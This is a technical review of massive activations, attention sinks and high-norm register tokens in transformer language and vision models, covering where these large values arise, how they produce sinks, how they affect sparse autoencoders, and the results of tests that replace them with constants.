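# Massive activations, attention sinks and high-norm register tokens: constants or irreducible components?

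## The three phenomena and the question they raise

Massive activations, attention sinks and high-norm patches are three related peculiarities of trained transformers, the neural networks behind current language models and many image models. A massive activation is a single internal number that is about a thousand or more times larger than is typical around it. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of the network's attention regardless of its meaning. High-norm patches occur in image models, where a few patches of a picture, mostly plain background, have internal vectors far longer than the rest. Researchers discovered the three separately but now largely study them together. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks alone.

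These phenomena matter for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its internal values. A common method rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few meaningful directions. A component that is enormous and nearly the same everywhere might be a constant that an analyst can subtract before applying this method, or it might be a working part of the network that no short sum of directions reproduces. Published work supports both readings, partly because people mean different things by "constant".

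### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens. In text these are words or pieces of words, and punctuation marks and line breaks get tokens of their own. Many models also put a special marker at the very start. Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to that vector:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

The running vector for a token is its residual stream. An activation is one number in that vector, at one token and in one dimension. The added term F comes from two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a learned bias, applies a simple nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second bias. A bias here is a constant that the block adds whatever the input is, so it is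 the natural comparison for anything suspected of being constant.

In GPT-2 and most language models since, each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (LLaMA2, a family of open models from Meta, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.) The residual stream itself stays unnormalized, so a huge value written by an early layer can persist through the later ones. That value also shrinks every other entry in the normalized copy. For example, if a vector has 1,000 entries of size 1 and a single entry of 1,000, its root mean square is about 31.6. Dividing by it reduces the large entry to 31.6 and the others, which carry the token's meaning, to about 0.03.

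An attention block has many heads working side by side; the base version of BERT, an early language model from Google, has 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head uses three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length in dimensions, is a logit s(i,j): a score for how much i should draw from j. A function named softmax turns the logits into weights,

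a(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,l)), summed over all tokens l that i can see,

and the head's output at i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Models that predict the next token add a causal mask, which lets a token see only itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore visible to every other, and it can attend to nothing but itself.

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head that attends from an object to its verb cannot give every token zero weight when there is no verb. Suppose one token has a logit of +2 and 100 others have −5. The exponentials are 7.39 for the first token and 0.0067 for each of the others, which total 0.67. The first token therefore gets 7.39 / 8.06, or about 92% of the attention, and the others get less than 0.1% each. Without the first token, each of the others would get 1%, and the head would output the average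 of 100 irrelevant values. With it, the output depends mostly on that token's value vector. If that vector is close to zero, the head is in effect switched off. If it is some fixed nonzero vector, the head adds nearly the same thing to every token. This is an implicit bias, a near-constant contribution that the network produces through activations instead of a bias parameter.

### How the phenomena came to light

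Sink-like attention was visible in BERT well before it had a name. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], a marker that separates stretches of text. A token that occurs twice in a 128-token segment would get about 1/64 on average. They suggested that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op" for a head when its function doesn't apply. They doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the segment for other heads to read, because at [SEP] itself the heads put more than 90% of their attention on the two [SEP] tokens and so gathered almost nothing from the rest of the segment. Slightly changing the attention to [SEP] also had little effect on BERT's output, which is consistent with a no-op.

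To save memory on very long texts, engineers store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named attention sinks after observing that models' predictions become far worse once the first tokens drop out of this store. In one test, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens stored and 5.40 with the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attributed the effect to softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one, and reasoned that models learn to use the first tokens as sinks because all later tokens can attend to them.

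Su and colleagues formally define a sink as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average total by some large factor, for instance 1,000. They add that a sink must also carry little information, because otherwise a very relevant word would qualify. The attention weights that each token gives out sum to one, so the average total is exactly 1, and a factor of 1,000 can only pick out sinks in sequences longer than 1,000 tokens. The sink ratio, which is the share of heads that put more than a set amount of attention on the first token, also works for short texts.

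Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) defined the large values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, a year after sinks were defined. They plotted residual streams and saw isolated spikes, at most four among some 40,000 values in their first example. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output, a definition they describe as loose. The spikes sit in a few dimensions that stay the same for every input. They occur on few tokens: the first one, in some models also delimiters such as a period or line break, and sometimes words like "and" or "of". A token that carries them is a spike token. Attention concentrates on spike tokens, whose logits are slightly above zero while most others are negative, much as in the example of +2 against −5. A massive activation is a number in one token's vector,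 whereas a sink is a pattern in the attention weights that other tokens assign.

High-norm patches were also discovered through a failure. A vision transformer splits an image into a grid of square patches, treats each patch as one token, and has no causal mask. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that DINOv2, a strong image model, did surprisingly badly when an object-finding method relied on its patch vectors. A small share of these vectors were about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most vector lengths (norms) were below 100, so the team set the cutoff at 150, which 2.37% of tokens exceeded. They warn that the cutoff varies between models. To keep the network from needing to overwrite real patches, they added register tokens, which are extra learned input tokens that hold no image content and are discarded at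 the end.

The two groups disagree about what these tokens contain. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues concluded that the large values in language models and the registers in image models both act as fixed biases. If Darcet and colleagues are right, subtracting the vectors would remove some information about the image.

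### The older outlier features

Large values, known as outliers, had caused engineers problems for some time before 2024. They interfere with quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest value into 127 steps. If the largest value is 60, each step is about 0.47 wide, and everything smaller than about 0.24 rounds to zero. A single outlier therefore wipes out much of the information in the ordinary values.

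In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found dimensions in BERT-type models that were abnormally large on up to 95% of tokens, and traced them to unusual normalization parameters. Setting 48 of these parameters to zero in BERT-base raised its loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 random ones raised it only to 2.31. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that became standard. They defined an outlier feature as a dimension that reaches a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. In models with 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers appeared at about 75% of positions but in only six dimensions.

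An outlier feature is therefore a whole dimension, read across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is one value at one token. Sun and colleagues looked for both in two LLaMA2 models. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none of these dimensions had massive activations. This separation follows partly from the definitions, since a dimension that is large on only one or two tokens of a long text can't meet the 6% rule. But the result also shows that the dimensions with massive activations are not moderately large on ordinary tokens. The two lines of research still overlap in places. For example, dimension 2100 of the larger LLaMA2 model has massive activations, and earlier work had found an outlying normalization weight there.

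The word "outlier" also covers values closer to massive activations. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) counted as an outlier any value more than six standard deviations from the mean. In BERT, over 97% of these were at delimiters, and in an image model most were on uninformative patches, many of them background. The paper's hypothesis is that the outliers are linked to the "no-op", in which a head that should leave a token unchanged puts its weight on a delimiter whose value vector is small. On this account, the other weights get close to zero only if the gap between logits is wide. Normalization shrinks the output of the feed-forward block before it, so that block has to output a very large value to produce the gap. Softmax never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps increasing that value.

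### Sparse autoencoders and signals that are always on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that an analyst trains on the activations of a larger one. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, turns an activation vector x into a list f of non-negative numbers, one for each latent; σ is a nonlinear function that sets many of them to zero. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of W_dec. The decoder sums these directions, weighted by f, and adds a fixed vector b_dec. There are more latents than dimensions in x; *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), for example, uses four times as many and lets 64 be active at once. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Dividing that error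 by the total variance of the activations gives the usual score, the fraction of variance unexplained.

A sparsity rule limits f, because the problem would be trivial without one. An L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the entries of f, and the number of active latents can then differ from token to token. TopK keeps the k highest entries and sets the rest to zero, with the same k for every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared the rules at 128 active latents and found that, for the same reconstruction error, TopK harmed the language model's predictions less than the alternatives did. However, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that the fixed k is a key drawback, because hard tokens may need more latents than easy ones.

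Both rules assume that most latents are off on most tokens. A component that is present on every token by the same amount causes no difficulty in principle, since b_dec can represent it. But if the amount varies, the L1 penalty applies to the component at every token, and under TopK it takes up one of the k places at every token. Because f can't be negative, a component that varies in both directions along a line needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. An SAE latent active on a large share of tokens, commonly more than 10%, is called a dense latent, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues find that dense latents tend to come in such pairs.

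When the component is very large, a TopK SAE can have many equally good ways to represent it. Delisle and Tan report that in the middle layers of the models they tested, 70 to 99.9% of all variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct a signal of size s along this direction, v. One latent pointing along v with activation s does so exactly. So do two latents pointing along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, where u is any direction at right angles to v, if each has activation s/√2, because their u parts cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their size, so it doesn't favor either solution as long as both fit within k. Since u can be any direction at right angles to v, there are infinitely many such pairs. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because the activations sum to s for the single latent and about 1.41 s for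 the pair.

A large shared offset can also stop the other latents from firing. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows by derivation that, in the limit where the offset is much larger than the signal, a TopK autoencoder only ever fires the k latents best aligned with the offset. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, 99.2% of them are then dead.

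### Four properties to keep apart

Whether these components are "just constants" is really four questions.

- **Constant across inputs:** does the component take the same value whatever the text or image? The direct test overwrites it with its average over other inputs and checks whether the output changes.
- **Present on all tokens:** does it occur everywhere, or only at a few positions?
- **Necessary to the model:** does performance fall if an experimenter sets it to zero?
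- **Expressible as one known direction:** can an analyst write it as a number times a fixed vector that is known in advance?

The bias in a feed-forward block is a single known vector that is constant and present on all tokens, and it may or may not be necessary. Other components have only some of these properties. For example, a signal that tracks the position in a sentence is present on every token but varies from one position to the next. The two tests by overwriting are also easy to confuse. If setting a component to zero causes damage, the model depends on that component, but the component may or may not carry information, because a model can also depend on a constant.

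The term "dense" needs the same care. Massive activations are sparse in both tokens and dimensions, but the attention they attract is dense, since nearly every later token puts some weight on the spike token and receives a contribution from it. Variance over a whole dataset can also mislead, because it depends on squared values. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 and the others have values around 1, that one token supplies 99.9% of the sum of squares. So a direction can dominate the variance and still be barely active on almost every token. b_dec adds the same vector to every token, so it cannot capture a massive activation, which occurs on only a few.

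A sink's contribution to the attention output can have a fixed direction but vary in size. In the softmax example, the sink got 92% of the weight. If one of the 100 other tokens matches the query and its logit rises from −5 to +2, the sink's share falls to 48%, so its contribution nearly halves even if its value vector never changes. An analyst could write that contribution as a known direction, but its size would reflect how much attention had shifted to a better match, and subtracting an average would erase that information.

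If a component is a "trivial constant", replacing it with an average taken from other inputs should cause no loss, a simple rule should identify the positions where it occurs, and the removed part should lie along directions known beforehand. An SAE trained on what remains should work normally. A component that is trivial in this sense may still be important.

An irreducible component would have to be a part left after the subtraction that varies with the input, affects the output, and cannot be rebuilt from a small set of latents, even with larger dictionaries and different sparsity rules. A poor SAE is not enough evidence, because TopK training can break even the signal along v into different pieces on every run, although that signal is a single line, as simple as a component can be.

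## Measurements of trained language models: where the large values arise and how they become sinks

The most direct way to study massive activations is to run a trained model on ordinary text and record its internal values. Sun, Chen and colleagues did this in 2024, and later groups traced the values to particular layers, matrices and single weights. These studies explain fairly well how a spike token forms and why many heads attend to it, though their accounts differ on some of the steps.

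### Sizes and locations

Sun, Chen and colleagues looked most closely at LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. In one example, the largest magnitude in a layer's output was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Magnitudes dropped steeply after the first few, to 45.7 for the tenth largest and 10.6 for the hundredth. The massive activations were all in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Results were similar in two other models, including Mixtral-8x7B.

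| Model | Dimensions | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Tokens that spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | first token; first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | first token; delimiters; some short words |

The tokens that spike differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token spikes. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break also spikes. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, other delimiters and words such as "and", "from" and "of" can spike as well. In LLaMA2-70B, the number 2 can also spike, but only in some contexts, such as dates and years. An analyst could therefore locate the spikes in LLaMA2-13B by position alone, but would need more than a list of words to locate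 them in LLaMA2-70B.

Fine-tuning these models for chat left the spikes in the same places with nearly the same values, except that Mixtral-8x7B lost its spikes on line breaks. Adding a start marker before the text did not change the positions of the spikes in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of the spikes moved to the marker.

The values are also stable relative to their size. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Those deviations are 5.5% of the average in both cases, and in LLaMA2-13B the figure was only about 1%. Ordinary activations vary by more than their own average. But if an analyst subtracted 2,557 from the first value's dimension in LLaMA2-7B on every spike token, a typical error of 141 would remain, about 700 times the median activation. A sparse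 autoencoder would then have to reconstruct vectors in which this dimension was still far larger than nearly all the others on those tokens.

The identical percentages and the example in the table both suggest that the two values rise and fall together. In the example, the ratios of 2,622 to 1,547 and of 802 to 477 are 1.69 and 1.68, so these are presumably the pairs of values on the first token and on the delimiter.

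Newer models show much the same pattern. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues found spikes in every model they examined from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In LLaMA3-8B, the spikes occur in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062.

One recent exception is LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a single dimension in this model has a very high value at all positions, up to five times as large as the next largest outlier, and compares it to a learned constant bias. Because this high value occurs on every token, the fixed vector b_dec in a sparse autoencoder could absorb most of it.

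### Rise, plateau and fall across the layers

The large values are absent at the start of the network, appear suddenly, stay nearly the same through most of the network and vanish near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked them by comparing the residual stream with the output of each block. They number the blocks in order, so each layer has an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block.

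In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 (the feed-forward block of layer 2) writes the large values, and block 62 (the feed-forward block of layer 31) removes them. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 (in layer 7) writes them, and blocks 70 and 72 (in the last two layers) remove them. The LLaMA2-7B indices agree with the older measurements, in which the values were nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30.

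The large value stays nearly constant through the middle layers because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Once an early block has added 2,557 to some dimension, the middle blocks hardly change the value, since they add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The late blocks then cancel it by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates the layer where the sudden rise happens in each of ten models and calls it the Massive Emergence Layer. It is layer 2 in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for mathematics problems, logic questions and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

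The large values don't always arise in a single layer. The two groups agree on Qwen3-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that blocks in layers 4 and 5 both write large values. Shi and colleagues also found evidence that other layers contribute. When they removed the feed-forward block of the emergence layer, large values still appeared in the middle of the network, although they faded in deeper layers. The spike normally forms in the emergence layer, but other layers can produce a weaker and less durable one.

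Shi and colleagues also saw massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers, but don't explain why. These activations may be the cancellation itself, since the blocks that remove a spike have to output values as large as the spike.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A block that turns moderate inputs into a value in the thousands needs a very high gain for some inputs. Its gain must be low for most inputs, or every token would spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute both properties to the structure of the feed-forward block.

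LLaMA and Qwen models use a version of this block with three matrices and no added biases:

F(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here x is the normalized copy of a token's vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_gate and W_up each turn x into a longer vector with one entry for each of the block's intermediate units, and W_down turns the products back into a vector of the original length. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, so 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03.

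The derivation starts from an observation about SiLU. In 1,024 sentences run through LLaMA2-7B, the list of gate values on spike tokens kept nearly the same direction and length when it passed through SiLU. For these tokens, SiLU(W_gate x) is therefore close to W_gate x, which the paper calls near-identity gating. Write g_i and u_i for the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up. Intermediate unit i then has the value (g_i · x)(u_i · x), and output dimension k is a weighted sum of such products:

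F(x)_k ≈ Σ_i W_down(k,i) (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ U_k x, where U_k = Σ_i W_down(k,i) g_i u_iᵀ

Each output dimension has its own matrix U_k, and its output is quadratic in the input x, so doubling x would quadruple it. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, S_k = (U_k + U_kᵀ)/2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a gain called an eigenvalue. To get the output, multiply each eigenvalue by the squared component of x along its eigenvector, then add the results.

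In LLaMA2-7B, the matrices U_k are exceptionally large for the spike dimensions, and only in the blocks that write or remove the spike. One eigenvalue λ of S_k is also orders of magnitude larger than the others. If s is its eigenvector, with length 1, the expression reduces to

F(x)_k ≈ λ (s · x)²

Normalization fixes the length of x at √d, where d is the number of dimensions (the learned scale can be folded into the matrices that follow). The component of x along s is therefore √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, and

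F(x)_k ≈ λ d cos² θ

The paper prints this last line as λ √d cos θ, which appears to be a slip because it leaves the projection unsquared. For example, with d = 4,096, λ = 2.5 and cos θ = 0.5, the squared form gives 2,560, close to the values observed in LLaMA2-7B, while the printed form gives 80. For a vector that points in a random direction, cos² θ averages 1/4,096, so the same gain would produce an output of only about 2.5. A single block can therefore write a very large value on one token and almost nothing on the next.

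Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that all the spike dimensions share nearly the same eigenvector s, so an input aligned with this trigger direction sets off all of them at once. They may share it because W_down has abnormally large entries connecting the spike dimensions to certain intermediate units, and for those units g_i and u_i point in almost the same direction.

Suppose that a single unit i accounts for nearly all of the effect. Then U_k is close to W_down(k,i) g_i u_iᵀ, and its symmetric part has just two nonzero eigenvalues:

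W_down(k,i) · (g_i · u_i ± |g_i||u_i|) / 2

When g_i and u_i are parallel, the eigenvalue with the minus sign is zero, which leaves a single dominant eigenvalue. The matrix g_i u_iᵀ is the same for every output dimension k, and only its coefficient W_down(k,i) changes. All spike dimensions would then have the same trigger, and the entries in column i of W_down would fix the ratios between their values. That would explain the constant ratio of about 1.7 in LLaMA2-7B.

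### One input dimension, one column, one weight

Near-identity gating is the weakest step in this derivation. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it in six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and found that it held approximately in only one.

Their own account needs SiLU to act as an identity only for units with positive gate values, which is a weaker assumption. When one entry of x, in dimension i, has a large value z and the others stay moderate, the gate value of intermediate unit j is roughly z · W_gate(j,i). SiLU passes a positive gate value almost unchanged and nearly removes a negative one. The corresponding value from W_up also grows in proportion to z, so each unit with a positive gate contributes an amount proportional to z², while units with negative gates drop out. The output therefore still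 grows quadratically, approaching z² times a fixed weighted sum of the columns of W_down.

To find out whether one such dimension exists, Mao and colleagues fed random five-token sequences to LLaMA3.2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions. They looked at the input to the feed-forward block that produces the spike. In one example, the first token, "stejně", had a value of 8.807 in dimension 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in all other dimensions. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in dimension 894, and none of them spiked.

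They then replaced the real inputs with random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved a vector's largest entry into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. Because the vectors were random, a large value in dimension 894 is enough to cause massive activations, whatever the rest of the vector contains.

The output side is just as concentrated. For dimension 894, column 1417 of W_down alone accounts for 99.98% of the mixture, measured by squared weights. The spike is therefore almost exactly that column multiplied by a number that depends on the token. This too is an approximation, because the theorem covers only the limit of very large z, and 8.8 is not very large. The two accounts would agree if the trigger direction s lay almost entirely along one dimension.

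Yu and colleagues traced the spikes to single entries of W_down, which they called super weights. Removing one can raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) built on this work in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, an open model, and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the outputs of W_down. Nine weights did so in every sample, and the next most frequent did so in 63%.

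They also set super weights to zero at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. This sharply raised perplexity in all five models they tried, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. For five other models they had no published positions, so they picked the weights with the largest magnitudes instead. Removing these had no measurable effect.

The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But the two groups differed in how the weights were chosen as well as in the models, so the test cannot show that those five models lack super weights. Under the amplifier account, a weight's size alone would be a poor guide to its effect, because a large entry of W_down has no effect unless its intermediate unit also takes a large value, and that requires an input aligned with the unit's rows in W_gate and W_up. Subramanian and colleagues similarly conclude that high magnitude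 is not sufficient.

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) locates the super weight of LLaMA2-7B at row 2533 and column 7890 of an early W_down. This row writes to dimension 2533, one of the two massive dimensions. The paper places the weight in the first feed-forward block rather than the second, probably because the count starts from zero. A weight in row 2533 can't write to dimension 1415, so the other large value must come from different entries of the matrix. The paper also reports that restoring the super weight in a compressed version of the matrix was not enough to restore the large activations. A whole column therefore describes the source better than a single weight.

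### Why the first token and some delimiters set it off

An amplifier of this kind acts only when a token's vector lines up with the trigger direction. The first token's vector almost always does. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item in each model's vocabulary at the start of the input. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items became spike tokens. In Qwen3-8B, 151,830 of 151,936 did, and the share was over 98% in every model tested. The items that did not spike were mostly rare characters whose starting vectors had hardly changed during training. At later positions, the same vocabulary items rarely spiked.

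The causal mask accounts for part of this. The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of exactly 1 in every head. The attention output at that position is then a fixed matrix times the token's normalized vector:

attention output = (Σ over heads of W_O W_V) · x

where W_V produces a head's value vector and W_O maps it back to the residual stream. Nothing else in the text can affect this result. Since feed-forward blocks also work on each token alone, the first token's residual stream depends only on which token it is, in every layer. If a model always receives the same marker at the start, the spike on that marker is a constant in the strictest sense, because the whole vector is identical for every text.

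Measurements of constancy are therefore more informative when the first token varies between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the start marker in their main experiments, so their averages cover many different first words. Shi and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B partly because it has no start marker, and found that after layer 7 the first token's vector still pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

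A fixed matrix explains why the surrounding text makes no difference, but not why some 150,000 different tokens end up near the same direction. That has to come from what the model learned during training, and the learned scale in the normalization step seems to contribute. Normalized vectors would all have the same length without this scale, which makes a vector longer if its large entries fall in dimensions with large scale factors. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token was much longer than the other tokens after normalization, with more of its length in the dimensions that have the largest scale factors. When they removed this normalization step, the spike remained but was much smaller. The value of 8.8 that Mao and colleagues measured after normalization in dimension 894 of LLaMA3.2-1B is a more extreme imbalance of the same sort.

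The causal mask lets delimiters attend to earlier tokens, but according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, many heads put most of a delimiter's attention on the delimiter itself, whatever text comes before it. This happens because the starting vectors of periods and line breaks are nearly parallel to the learned scale of the normalization in early attention blocks, so they come out of it unusually long. The attention output is then close to the fixed matrix product above, and the token moves towards the same trigger direction as a first token.

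This account does not explain why LLaMA2-7B spikes only on the first period or line break, even though every period has the same starting vector. A later period may divide its attention between itself and the earlier one, whose key is similar, so that it is no longer isolated.

### What normalization does to a spike token

For a spike token, the normalized copy that the next attention block receives is a very unusual vector. Take LLaMA2-7B, with d = 4,096 and the two average values 2,557 and −1,507. The root mean square of the vector is

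√((2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096) = √2,151 ≈ 46.4

The other 4,094 entries are too small to visibly change this number. Dividing by it gives about 55.1 and −32.5 for the two large entries, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes about 0.004, compared with a typical size of 1 for normalized entries on an ordinary token. Normalization therefore preserves two large numbers in a spike token's vector and erases nearly everything else, including most of the information about which word it was.

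Normalization also removes the size of the spike. The two smaller values in the LLaMA2-7B example, 802 and 477, have a root mean square of 14.6. After division they are about 55.0 and 32.7, almost the same as for the pair three times their size. Normalization preserves the ratio between the large values, and the amplifier keeps this ratio nearly fixed. The variation of 5.5% from text to text also has little effect if both values change in proportion. The normalized vector is therefore much closer to a constant than the vector in the residual stream.

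Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B by measuring the cosine similarity between spike tokens. The tokens differed from one another before block 4, but after it their similarities were close to 1, which means that their vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Sun, Chen and colleagues had plotted the effect two years earlier in LLaMA2-7B and in Phi-2, which uses ordinary layer normalization. In their plots, the normalized vectors of a first word and a line break were extremely similar.

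The same arithmetic makes the end of the plateau harder to understand. The late blocks also receive normalized copies, in which the first token and the delimiter are nearly identical, yet these blocks would have to subtract 2,622 from one and 802 from the other. The small remaining differences between the two vectors would have to determine how much is subtracted.

### From a constant vector to an attention sink

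Since the normalized vector of a spike token has only two large entries, its key depends on just two rows of the head's key matrix. In LLaMA2-7B,

key ≈ 55.1 · (row for the first large dimension) − 32.5 · (row for the second)

A spike token's key is therefore nearly the same vector in every text. Across spike tokens, a head's keys occupy only one or two of its 128 dimensions, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues. LLaMA models then rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the keys of a first token and a later delimiter still differ by a known rotation.

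A constant key becomes a sink only if the head's queries match it. The gap between +2 and −5 in the earlier softmax example requires a query's dot product with the spike token's key to exceed its dot products with the other keys by about 79 (7 × √128). In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token has the highest logit for almost any query. In other heads, the queries lie closer to ordinary keys, and attention depends on the content of the text.

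There is less evidence for this geometry than for the amplifier. The paper illustrates it with only one head of each kind, using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and can distort the distances between them. But the prediction that spike tokens attract attention as soon as they exist is well supported. In LLaMA2-7B, the spikes form in layer 2, and attention concentrates on those tokens from layer 3 onwards.

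The same reasoning applies to the value vectors as to the keys, since both come from the same normalized input. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output at each token into contributions from spike tokens and from all other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, plots of the spike-token contribution looked nearly identical from one token to the next. They also looked very similar across four different prompts in each of layers 3, 15 and 30. This similarity is the basis for describing the contribution as an implicit bias. However, the plots average over many numbers and would not reveal a head whose weight on the sink changes from token to token.

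In some heads, the amount of attention on the sink depends on the text. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed its first occurrence, are an example. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator* (Li, 2026) reports that three induction heads in GPT-2 behave as sinks on general text, with 79 to 97% of their attention on the start marker. Li then gave the models a random sequence followed by an exact copy of it. On the second copy, induction heads moved 84 to 93% of their attention to the matching place in the first. The size of the sink's contribution therefore carried information about whether the text was repeating.

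The order of events also complicates the claim by Shi and colleagues that massive activations cause sinks and that softmax is not the root cause. In Qwen3-4B, they observed a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before that layer's feed-forward block produces the massive activation. They attribute this sink to a direction that the first token's vector already has by then. If so, a head can form a sink from a distinctive direction alone, without a massive activation.

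How much a model relies on the spike also depends on its design. In LLaMA3-8B, Li found that holding three massive dimensions at fixed values made the sink disappear. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use standard layer normalization, produce their sinks in other ways. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that had sinks but only small spikes.

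## Interventions and probes: what happens when the large values are replaced by constants

The large values in LLaMA2-7B vary by only about 5.5% from text to text, but this variation is still hundreds of times the size of an ordinary activation. Measuring it doesn't show whether the model uses it, so researchers overwrite the values as the model runs, let the remaining layers continue from the altered state, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

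### What each replacement can show

Setting a value to zero tests whether the model depends on it, and setting it to its average over other texts tests whether the model uses the variation around that average. The second test's result depends on which tokens are averaged. Suppose the first token of every text has a value of 2,500 in some dimension and the other 99 tokens have 0. The average over first tokens is 2,500, and writing it back at the first position changes nothing. The average over all tokens is 25. Writing 25 to every token removes 99% of the spike and raises the other 99 tokens from 0 to 25. The model could then fail even though the original values are the same in every text.

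A position mean avoids this problem if the spikes always occur at the same positions. The experimenter computes one average for first tokens, another for second tokens and so on, then replaces each value with the average for its position. In the example, this restores 2,500 and the zeros exactly. If a position mean damages the predictions, the model uses something about the value that position does not determine.

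The number of edits also matters, because later layers can write the large value again after a single edit. Repeating the edit after every layer prevents this.

### Zero and mean replacement in LLaMA2

Sun, Chen and colleagues edited the residual stream once, at the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B). They took the averages from 100 sequences of one text collection and tested the edited models on three others: Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19). They also measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

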